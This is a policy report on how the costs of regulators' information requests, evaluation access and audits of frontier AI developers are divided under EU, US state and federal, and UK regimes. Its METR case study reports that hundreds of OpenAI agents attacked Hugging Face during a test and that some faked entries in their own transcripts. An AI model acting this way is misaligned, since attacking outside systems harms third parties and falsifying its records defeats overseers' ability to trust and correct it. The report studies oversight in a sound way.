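# Who Pays for Information Requests, Evaluation Access and Audits of Frontier AI Developers

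## What regulators and auditors ask for, and what it costs to answer

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Governments, public testing institutes and private auditors want to know what these models can do, how the companies test them, and whether the companies keep their own safety promises. Both sides pay for this work. The outside groups must hire people who can run the tests and interpret the results. The developer must pull engineers off other work, have lawyers review documents before handing them over, and often supply the computing power for the testing.

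How to divide that bill between the requester and the party that answers is unsettled. Requesters that pay nothing have little financial reason to keep their questions narrow, but if they have to pay, they may leave important questions unasked, especially if they are public bodies with fixed budgets. Weighing these concerns requires knowing roughly what the demands involve and how much they cost to answer, and there is little public evidence on the cost.

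### Three kinds of demand

An information request is a demand for documents, data or written answers, usually made by a regulator and backed by law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sent such requests to AI companies, and the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly requests to developers of very large models. In the European Union, a third of the members of the AI Act's scientific panel can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a developer, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

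Evaluation access is the permission and technical means for an outsider to test a model. It ranges from sending ordinary queries through an API, the interface through which software sends text to a model and gets text back, to inspecting the model's internal computations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the nonprofit METR and the evaluation company Apollo Research all seek evaluation access, but they usually can't compel developers to grant it. OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that when developers grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

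An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, governance records and figures on how the company allocates its computing power. Such an audit therefore combines an information request, evaluation access and interviews. They rank audits on four levels of assurance, and today's best practice reaches only the lowest. The next level requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, so it would presumably cost more.

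*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines a narrower check, in which an outsider assesses only whether a company follows its own published safety framework. The possible reviewers it names include the Big Four accounting firms, METR, security testers and law firms. Such exercises are also starting to recur. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one risk assessment exercise for February to March 2026 and another for August to October.

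### From receipt to delivery

In January 2024 the FTC, which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, ordered companies to report on their investments in and partnerships with AI developers. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* was for a competition study rather than a safety inquiry, but it is the clearest public example of what an information request involves, and its text sets out the full procedure.

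One specification covers all documents "prepared by or for any senior management" since January 2022 that relate to any of six subjects. Some subjects are narrow, such as exclusivity between the two partners, but another is competitive conditions for any cloud computing or generative AI product or service, expressly including microchips and training data. Senior management includes the whole board, every officer, and the most senior person responsible for each of seven functions, from pricing to supplier relationships. A document counts if it discusses a subject even in part, so the request covers a hundred-page board pack with one paragraph on competition for AI chips. For a large cloud company, the request could cover a good share of everything its leadership read in two years.

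It is harder to say whether this makes the specification overbroad. A request is overbroad if part of it costs more to answer than the information is worth for its purpose, and nobody outside the FTC knows what the documents were worth to its study. Elsewhere in the same order, the FTC asked for documents "sufficient to show" how the partners deal with each other. That wording costs less to answer because a company can pick good examples instead of searching every director's mailbox.

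A company that received the order had 45 days to respond. In the first 14 it had to tell FTC staff whether it held everything they wanted, name whoever held the rest, and arrange a call about its response. It then had to work out whose files were relevant, copy their email and documents, and filter them. Before filtering with search terms or software, the company had to describe its method in writing. It also had to supply accuracy statistics and random samples of the documents the filter excluded. Lawyers then read the remaining documents and logged each one they withheld as legally privileged, with its authors, recipients and dates. The company turned each email into page images with 22 fields of metadata, numbered every page, and translated anything not in English. Finally, a company officer swore to the report.

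Evaluation access takes less paperwork and more engineering. The developer and the tester agree on scope and usually sign a nondisclosure agreement. Engineers prepare a version of the model, provide API access, set usage limits, and help when something breaks. According to METR (2026), for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without its usual safeguards), the model's raw written reasoning, a setup guide for outside assessors, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. OpenAI's legal and communications staff then had to approve METR's post before publication.

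An audit takes managers' time from the start. Homewood and colleagues expect senior managers to negotiate the terms and lawyers to oversee the reviewer's access. They suggest a dedicated liaison and a structured kick-off meeting to shorten the rest of the process. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposed scheme, the company can then correct factual errors. Its board receives the full report, and the public receives a summary or a redacted version.

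### What the developer pays for

Compliance cost is what a developer spends or loses in answering a demand. It has five main parts: staff time, legal and trade-secret review, computing power, security arrangements, and delay to a release. These differ a lot in how well an outsider could check a bill for them.

Invoicing staff time as hours multiplied by a wage can overstate or understate what a request costs the developer. A timesheet doesn't show whether the hours were necessary, or whether the engineers would have done the same work anyway. For example, a company that has just had a serious incident will investigate it even without an auditor. Some of the work also benefits the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, says that outside assessment can bring expertise that complements internal safety work. But a wage understates the loss if the auditor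 needs one of the few researchers on whom a training run depends.

The cost of legal and trade-secret review is easy to document when outside lawyers do the work and invoice for it. But the developer decides how much review is enough, and the review mostly protects the developer, so a nervous company will spend more than a relaxed one to answer the same request.

The developer can measure the computing power a tester used by counting tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), then multiply by the list price. But the developer's actual cost depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. If they would have been idle, the extra cost is little more than electricity, while if paying customers were waiting, it is the lost sale. A model that the company doesn't sell has no list price.

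Security arrangements include document review rooms, escorts, controls on equipment brought in or out, vetting of reviewers, and logs of every file they open. A developer could invoice for all of these, though a review room built for one auditor will also serve the next, so its expense has to be divided between them. The risk that remains after these precautions is also a cost, but nobody can invoice for it. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties of all kinds caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that even API access can help an outsider copy a model's abilities or extract its training data.

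Delaying a release may well be the largest part of the cost, and it is the hardest part to verify. The public record on testing time is patchy. The best collection is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model drafted and miclchen spot-checked. According to that list, UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, while METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days where they used to get weeks. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Extending testing from three working days to 20 could delay a release by 17 working days, but only if nothing else was holding it back. The developer's own safety tests,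 server capacity and marketing may also not be ready, and only the developer knows what set the release date.

A developer can sometimes lower one cost of an audit by spending more on another. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied their depth of access to a model, the number of queries they could make, and their size. More queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditors estimated whether a simple classifier treats two groups differently. But access to the model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped in a false answer. So a company that fears leaks can offer extra queries instead of deeper access for some questions, spending more on computing and less on security, but the auditor could not answer other questions without the deeper access.

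Compliance cost is separate from the requester's own cost, which covers salaries, test design and any computing the requester buys. In its June progress report, METR (2026) credits donors for its ability to hire. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that building a harder cybersecurity test responsibly would mean buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the test, and none of that would appear in a developer's accounts. The auditor's fee is a third cost, which Homewood and colleagues say typically grows with the time the work takes. When the developer pays this fee, it comes out of the developer's budget, as the compliance cost does, but the main concern about the fee is the auditor's independence.

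Computing power counts as part of the requester's cost if a tester buys its own API credits, and as part of the compliance cost if the developer provides them for free.

### The METR investigation of 2026

One large case has a published cost estimate. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR took no payment, in line with its standing policy.

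On July 29, the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope.

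The investigators were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits, because the early data was incomplete. They began with about 80 transcripts of agents at work and received about 200 more during the first visit. Checks by METR and then by OpenAI indicated that this set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI produced about 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set, and the combined collection covered the vast majority of the activity. The investigators learned only then that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts. If OpenAI had held them to two days, it would have saved money, but the published account would not have included this finding.

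The work took so much computing power because AI agents did most of the reading. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people couldn't read over a thousand of them in six days. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. According to TNW, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained that the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time". The credits replaced reading that METR would otherwise have needed staff to do, which moved a cost from the requester to the developer.

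The $400,000 is far from the whole cost, because it is METR's estimate for tokens alone. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI put further work into building the datasets, repeating one of METR's analyses on a larger sample, and four rounds of comments or redactions on drafts. No cost has been published for any of this or for the investigators' own time.

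The case also suggests how hard it is to judge a developer's claim that a request is burdensome. On August 3 METR proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial additional time, and METR went ahead with the data it had. Less than two weeks later OpenAI supplied a narrower set, selected by a simple text search for agents that had used the main message board, and METR judged it close to complete. OpenAI may have been right about the original proposal, but METR could not check this on August 3, and the easier version of the request emerged only after both sides had spent more time with the data.

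### Other published figures

Evaluation runs have the best-documented costs because software logs their usage. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public comparison of AI agents, reported the total cost of its own runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) includes that figure and calculates others from token use, chip hours and rental prices. *EarlyEval* (2026) takes its numbers from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that records the cost of each run.

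| Evaluation run | Published cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), one pass | Several hundred dollars | Measured cost, in *EarlyEval* |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software tasks with images), one pass | Over $2,200 for the costliest of three models | Measured cost, in *EarlyEval* |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks), one agent | $7.80 to $2,829 | Leaderboard records, in Hugging Face |
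| MLE-Bench (75 machine-learning competitions), one pass | About $5,500 | Calculation by Hugging Face from chip hours and tokens |
| PaperBench (replicating 20 research papers), one agent | About $9,500 | Calculation by Hugging Face, including grading |
| 21,730 agent runs, 9 models on 9 benchmarks | About $40,000 | The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team's own total |
| The same, with eight repeats | About $320,000 | Multiplication by Hugging Face |

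The last row is included because agents' results vary so much that a single pass proves little. It shows that one careful comparison of nine models costs an amount in the same range as METR's token bill. These figures are all computing costs, mostly at the prices outside customers pay, and they come from benchmark comparisons rather than safety tests of unreleased models, so they are a rough and probably low guide to what evaluation access costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running SWE-bench Verified on some models had risen to thousands of dollars. It also noted that private evaluation firms such as Artificial Analysis don't disclose some of their benchmark costs, so the record is incomplete even for benchmarks.

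The closest thing to an official estimate of compliance staffing comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that proposed quarterly reporting under President Biden. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) reports that the bureau estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for zero to 15 companies. That is 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 each for five. If lawyers did all 333 hours at $100.61 an hour, a wage from a California estimate that Rinehart also discusses, each company would pay about $33,500 a year.

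Industry groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low. Rinehart found a dollar figure from one critic of the estimate, $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, but that critic is the chief executive of a firm that helps shops accept cryptocurrency and may not be well placed to judge the costs for frontier AI developers. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to answer as compliance officers, and they estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. The spread shows how uncertain such estimates are, but the answers are weak evidence of the actual burden. Official estimates have a poor record too. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

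European figures don't transfer well either. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues for automating compliance, cites earlier estimates that the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of AI system, or up to 17% of a system's total expense. Neither estimate is specific to frontier developers. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 17% of the training cost alone would be $17 million, while €400,000 would be well under 1% of that cost.

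No reliable public figure exists for what legal review, security arrangements or release delays cost a frontier developer. There is also none for the full cost of answering any one information request, or of an audit as deep as Brundage and colleagues have in mind.

### Three rules for dividing the bill

Under a developer-pays rule, the developer bears its own compliance cost, whatever the requester asks for. Under a requester-pays rule, the requester reimburses the developer's reasonable compliance cost. Under a threshold rule, the developer pays up to a set amount, and the requester pays some or all of the reasonable cost above it. Requester-pays and threshold rules are both forms of cost-shifting, which means moving some or all of the compliance cost from the developer to the requester.

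In the Hugging Face case OpenAI bore its own costs, as it would under a developer-pays rule. Under a requester-pays rule, METR, a nonprofit, would have owed up to $400,000 for tokens, plus the cost of OpenAI's staff time. With a threshold of, say, $250,000, METR would have owed at most $150,000 of the token bill, plus some or all of whatever OpenAI could reasonably claim for its staff and lawyers. A dispute would start over the staff and legal costs, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about them.

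## Who pays under current laws and bills on frontier AI

OpenAI gave METR's investigators access voluntarily, but developers also bear their own costs when a law compels them to answer. None of the laws, bills and proposals compared below requires a public body to reimburse a developer's compliance costs. Most don't mention those costs at all, so the developer pays by default if the law obliges it to hand something over and gives it no right to payment.

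The regimes differ more in how they fund the requester. Taxpayers fund the European Commission's AI staff and UK AISI, while New York charges large developers for the running costs of its oversight office. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would charge developers a narrow registration fee and have them hire independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that a government has licensed or certified. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would instead send developers' fees to IVOs through a fund that the regulator runs.

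| Regime | Who may demand what | Who bears the developer's cost | Who funds the requester | Main gap on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Commission: documents, information, model access | Developer, by default | EU budget | No clause on the cost of answering |
| California SB 53 (in force) | State: safety frameworks, incident reports, risk summaries | Developer, by default | State budget | No clause on the cost of answering |
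| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | No one can require an audit | The company that chooses an audit | The same company, as the auditor's client | Who would pay if audits became compulsory |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | State: safety frameworks, incident reports, disclosure statements | Developer, by default | Assessments on large developers | No clause on the cost of answering |
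| UK AISI (no statute) | No power to demand; access by agreement | Developer, if it agrees | UK taxpayers | Left to each agreement |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Auditors and IVOs: broad access; federal officials: the resulting reports | Developer, by default | Registration fee for one task; no named source for the rest | IVOs' pay and extra assessments |
| ARI blueprint (proposal) | Federal examiners, later also IVOs: tests and inspections | Developer, by default | Developers' fees for IVOs; "dedicated funding" for examiners | Source of the examiners' funding |

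### European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, cover every frontier model sold in the EU. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a developer for the documentation the act already requires and any additional information needed to assess compliance. Requests from the act's scientific panel of independent experts must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must supply the information, and the article has no clause on the cost of doing so.

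Existing documentation is fairly cheap to hand over because the developer had to write it anyway. "Any additional information" could cost far more, since the company may have to search old records or assemble data it has never put in one place. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before sending a request, but it doesn't have to. There, the company can explain which version of a question would be cheap to answer. METR and OpenAI arrived at a cheaper version of a data request in roughly this way.

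The risk of fines also raises the developer's costs. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, so it makes sense for the company to spend heavily on legal checks, which the Commission doesn't pay for, before it sends anything.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article does not specify whether the developer can charge the Commission for API calls and engineers' time. It leaves the detailed arrangements to implementing rules, which could settle this.

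Under Article 69 of the act, national governments that call on the scientific panel for help may have to pay fees for the experts' time. Those fees go to the experts, not to the company under investigation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about access. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign promise "adequate free access" for independent external evaluators once a model is on the market, including access to its most capable versions and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The code also calls for adequate computing budgets and engineering support for evaluation teams. This puts a developer-pays rule in writing, though how much developers must provide depends heavily on what counts as "adequate". Free access with a low usage limit would have been little use to METR's investigators, who needed OpenAI to raise their limit tenfold.

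The Commission began using its powers in August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The requests, presumably under Article 91, concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. A Commission spokesman confirmed the requests after several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

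No one has published what the answers cost. For a very rough sense of scale, suppose each company spent $33,500, the yearly cost that follows from the US Commerce Department's estimate of reporting hours. Thirty companies would then spend about $1 million between them, and the true figure could easily be several times higher. Sending the same questions to 30 companies instead of one costs the Commission little extra until the answers arrive, while it multiplies the cost of answering by about 30. (The Commission does have to pay people to read the answers, so its own costs aren't fixed.)

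### California and New York

California's main frontier law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Because these are standing duties, developers know in advance what they have to produce and can build the work into their normal operations. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, charge developers a fee, or reimburse them.

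In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors, both described in a law-firm summary published by Mondaq. AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts certain AI audits in the state to register, starting in 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires developers to get an audit, so a developer that wants one hires and pays the auditor and covers its own cost of hosting the audit.

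In return for this spending, a company can point to its SB 813 audit if someone sues it over harm from its model. Having gone through the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That may be worth a lot to a company facing large claims, but no court has yet decided how much weight it carries. The state agency in charge must also let companies reuse earlier audits that met substantially similar requirements. Mondaq calls this a significant cost saving, although someone still has to check what the earlier audit missed.

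Auditors will probably pass on some of their costs through their fees. For example, they must keep audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and an IVO must report annually on its methods and any funding sources relevant to its independence. Mondaq lists no charge on developers to fund the register or the credential.

Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 could lead to something more expensive. It told the agency to work with national experts and send recommendations to the governor's office by November 16, 2026. Two of the four questions it listed are whether to place IVO staff on site at frontier developers and whether IVOs should verify the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The other two concern a government-verified "kill switch" for models and wider incident reporting. Funding isn't on the list, but it would be hard to recommend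 placing auditors on site without addressing it, because they would need salaries all year, not just during a single review.

New York went further on funding. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027. Its reporting duties resemble California's, but it also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay assessments that cover its operating costs. These assessments are an industry levy, a compulsory charge on regulated companies that funds their regulator.

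A large developer in New York will therefore pay its own compliance costs and a share of the office's costs. The levy is in a sense the opposite of cost-shifting, since it moves the requester's expenses to the party that answers. It gives the office a source of money outside the state's general funds, where it would compete with schools and hospitals, but it doesn't make each question more expensive for the office to ask.

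### Access by agreement

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and taxpayers fund it. The government gave its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, an initial £100 million in 2023, and the institute has since put its budget at about £66 million a year. Developers don't pay a levy to fund the institute, which gets evaluation access through agreements with them.

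A developer that agrees to a test normally pays to prepare the model and support the testers. It can also refuse, which limits how much the institute can ask for. If a request would take too much engineering time or delay a release too long, the developer may give the institute less access than it wanted. The ability to refuse protects developers from expensive requests without anyone having to reimburse them, but it also protects a developer that wants to avoid an awkward finding.

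Federal access in the United States is also voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to develop a framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

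Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make federal testing compulsory. Before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, plus information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. The main burden on the developer would probably be the delay, which the deadline limits to about 60 days per review. Gottheimer introduced the bill on November 10, and as of MeriTalk's report it was with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

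Another proposal, Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, would create a federal authority, funded entirely by charter fees from the industry, to approve AI companies and manage testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that this is a legislative framework and not yet an introduced bill. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it's too early to estimate who would pay the fees or how large they would be.

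### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed federal proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Its cost to a company depends mostly on which of two tiers the company is in. A "large frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, over the previous three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large frontier developer", the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending.

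Under section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, every large developer must have a third party audit its compliance with its own safety framework once a year. The developer "may compensate" the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. Since the wording is "may", an auditor such as METR could presumably do the work unpaid. The developer must give the auditor timely access to all records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the audit, but can impose security measures such as on-premises review and limits on note-taking. These measures raise both sides' costs, which the developer would normally bear under this bill.

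Very large developers must also retain an IVO to assess continually whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. Section 6 requires this in addition to the annual audit. The IVO must report at least every six months. After each report, the company has 14 days to describe its response to the recommendations, and within 30 days it must send the government a further report and publish a redacted copy of the assessment. A very large developer therefore faces at least three outside reports a year, one from the auditor and two from the IVO, in addition to quarterly summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, an annual review of its framework, and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model.

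Section 5 doesn't specify how an IVO is paid. The word "retain" suggests that the developer hires and pays the IVO, as in section 4. But the ban on payment that depends on the result appears only in the section on annual audits. The bill leaves conflicts of interest and funding transparency for IVOs to regulations from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to write them.

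The IVO also decides how often to report, subject to the six-month minimum and any regulations. If it charges by the hour, it has some control over how much paid work it gets. I wouldn't read much into this on its own, because an IVO might well have good reasons to report more often when a company's models are changing quickly. But the bill doesn't cap the number of reports or the price of each one.

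Under Section 5(h), the Under Secretary may at any time require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, or require an IVO to prepare one. They can do so to reproduce earlier findings, check whether the company has fixed a problem, or monitor a significant change in risk. Suppose the Under Secretary orders an IVO to repeat an analysis that uses $400,000 of computing power, about as much as METR's investigation. The bill doesn't settle whether the IVO can charge the developer or must absorb the cost, and it doesn't require the Commerce Department to pay. An IVO that expects such orders would probably charge higher fees from the start, so the developer would end up paying either way.

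The government's powers to demand information are narrower than the auditors'. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can obtain the unredacted IVO report and its supporting materials on request, and a redacted version of the annual audit. The Under Secretary can add items to incident reports and to the reports that follow each assessment, but only by regulation. Sections 5 to 9 give officials no general power to order other documents from a developer or to test its models themselves. Most of what the government learns would come from work that developers have already paid for, which keeps the cost of gathering it off the federal budget.

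The government would still have to fund much of its own work. Section 4(k) requires large developers to register each year and pay a fee "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". That covers only collecting names, addresses, ownership details and contacts, and publishing a list of the companies that have filed. If two officials costing $200,000 each ran the register and ten companies filed, each company would pay $40,000, the same as the penalty for four days without a current registration.

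The fee doesn't cover licensing IVOs, writing regulations, reading incident reports or reviewing assessments. The bill has no appropriation for these tasks, so Congress would have to fund them through separate spending laws. The agency also may not be able to keep the registration fees. US agencies normally have to pass the money they collect to the Treasury unless a statute lets them keep it, and section 4(k) doesn't clearly do so.

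Sections 7 to 9 add no funding either. Section 7 calls for an annual report by the Government Accountability Office on the IVO market. Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, and provides no compensation for lost sales. A developer can contest the order at a hearing and, once it becomes final, in court.

Section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in frontier-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws Section 9 targets. It's debatable whether New York's assessment counts as a substantive obligation, but if the duties behind it no longer applied, the state office would have far less to oversee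 and less reason to charge for it.

The bill may change a lot before any vote. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Politico later reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan's new version would keep stricter state laws and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Trahan published a summary on November 19 but had not released the bill text by November 26 (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 has to start again.

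CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI, which would have to pay for the audits, supports this central requirement but not the whole bill. This is some evidence that the largest developers consider the cost tolerable. It is weaker evidence about the price of an IVO assessment, since the bill would create the licensed market and no one has yet paid for an assessment under it.

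### The ARI blueprint

ARI's plan differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who examines developers. ARI argues that no healthy IVO market exists today, so federal staff should examine every covered developer from the start. One team would test models, and another would continuously examine safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve examines the largest banks. The plan would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

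This would put much more of the requester's cost on the government. ARI wants "dedicated funding and hiring authority" for the examiners but doesn't say where the money would come from. It could come from general taxation or a levy like New York's, which would affect developers quite differently. Either way, companies would pay their own compliance costs, including the cost of quarterly disclosures on how far AI has automated their research and an extra filing within four business days of any material change.

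If enough qualified IVOs emerge, ARI's plan would bring them in gradually. The plan covers five risk areas, from chemical and biological threats to loss of control. In the second phase, the government and one IVO chosen by the developer would both examine each area. In the third phase, the developer would choose one IVO for each area and the government would assign another. Private examinations would rise from up to five per cycle in the second phase to up to ten in the third, although one IVO could cover several areas with the right accreditation. If each examination cost the same, the developer's bill for private auditors would double. The government would also continue to do some examinations itself.

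Developers would pay the examination fees into a regulator-run fund, which would pay the IVOs. ARI would also cap the share of an IVO's revenue from any one developer. These measures are meant to protect the IVOs' independence and don't reduce what the developer pays.

The blueprint is less clear about who pays for follow-up investigations. If a company's disclosure looks suspicious, the regulator may examine the company itself or "contract an accredited IVO" to do it. Such a contract suggests that the regulator pays, but the blueprint also has developers pay all examination fees. If the regulator did pay, each investigation would use some of its budget, giving it a financial reason to choose its targets carefully. The developer would still pay its own costs of answering.

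## Arguments for charging the requester and for charging the developer

The economic case for making requesters pay comes mostly from American civil lawsuits. During discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand documents from the other, send it written questions and question its witnesses under oath. A demand that takes one lawyer an afternoon to write can take the other side months to answer, so lawyers and economists have argued for decades about who should pay for the response.

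### The rule that the responder pays

In US federal courts, the party responding to a discovery request normally pays the cost of complying. The usual authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Oppenheimer Fund, Inc. v. Sanders*. The plaintiffs in that class action needed a list of the investors they claimed to represent so that they could notify them, and compiling it would cost $16,000. The Court held that the class action rules applied, not the discovery rules, and that the trial judge should not have charged the defendants, so the plaintiffs had to pay. It mentioned the presumption that the responder pays only when comparing the case with discovery.

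Larimore and Hamilton (2018), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly advocacy group, argue that this remark was not part of the Court's reasoning and deserves less weight than judges give it. As an exception to the presumption, a responder can ask the judge for protection from "undue burden or expense", and the judge can make the requester pay as a condition of getting the information. But Elliott (2018), in *How We Got Here*, complains that neither the Court nor the committee that writes the rules has explained what makes a burden undue, so judges almost always leave the cost with the responder.

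Elliott also dislikes the term "cost-shifting", because it implies that the cost naturally starts on one side. Both sides' activity produces the cost, and the law has to choose who bears it. In AI, too, answering a regulator costs money both because the regulator asked and because the developer built something that the regulator has reason to ask about.

Whether the requester or the developer pays mattered less when copying was hard. Elliott recalls a former antitrust litigator saying that, before the photocopier, lawyers in a complex case would typically have four or five documents copied for trial. A survey of major companies that Elliott cites found that, by 2008, the average major case that went to trial involved almost 5 million pages of discovery, of which 4,772 became exhibits. These figures show how much work a requester can now create, although the other pages weren't necessarily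 a waste, since someone may have to read a thousand pages to find the one that matters.

### Why free requests go too far

In 1994, Cooter and Rubinfeld, in *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery*, set out the incentive problem formally. Suppose a plaintiff is considering one more request. Let ΔV be the amount that the answer would add to the expected value of the plaintiff's claim, Δr the plaintiff's own added cost, and Δc the defendant's added cost. The request is a misuse of discovery if

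ΔV < Δr + Δc

and it is abuse if the plaintiff knows this. A plaintiff who pays only its own costs will keep asking until ΔV falls below Δr. Since Δr is smaller than the two costs together, the plaintiff goes past the point where misuse begins. This is their Proposition 8. Proposition 9 is that a plaintiff who must also pay Δc will stop once ΔV no longer exceeds the combined cost, so the misuse disappears.

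Both propositions assume that each extra dollar spent on discovery adds less to the claim than the one before. They also assume that the two sides don't bargain. If they did, the defendant could pay the plaintiff to drop any request that cost more to answer than it was worth.

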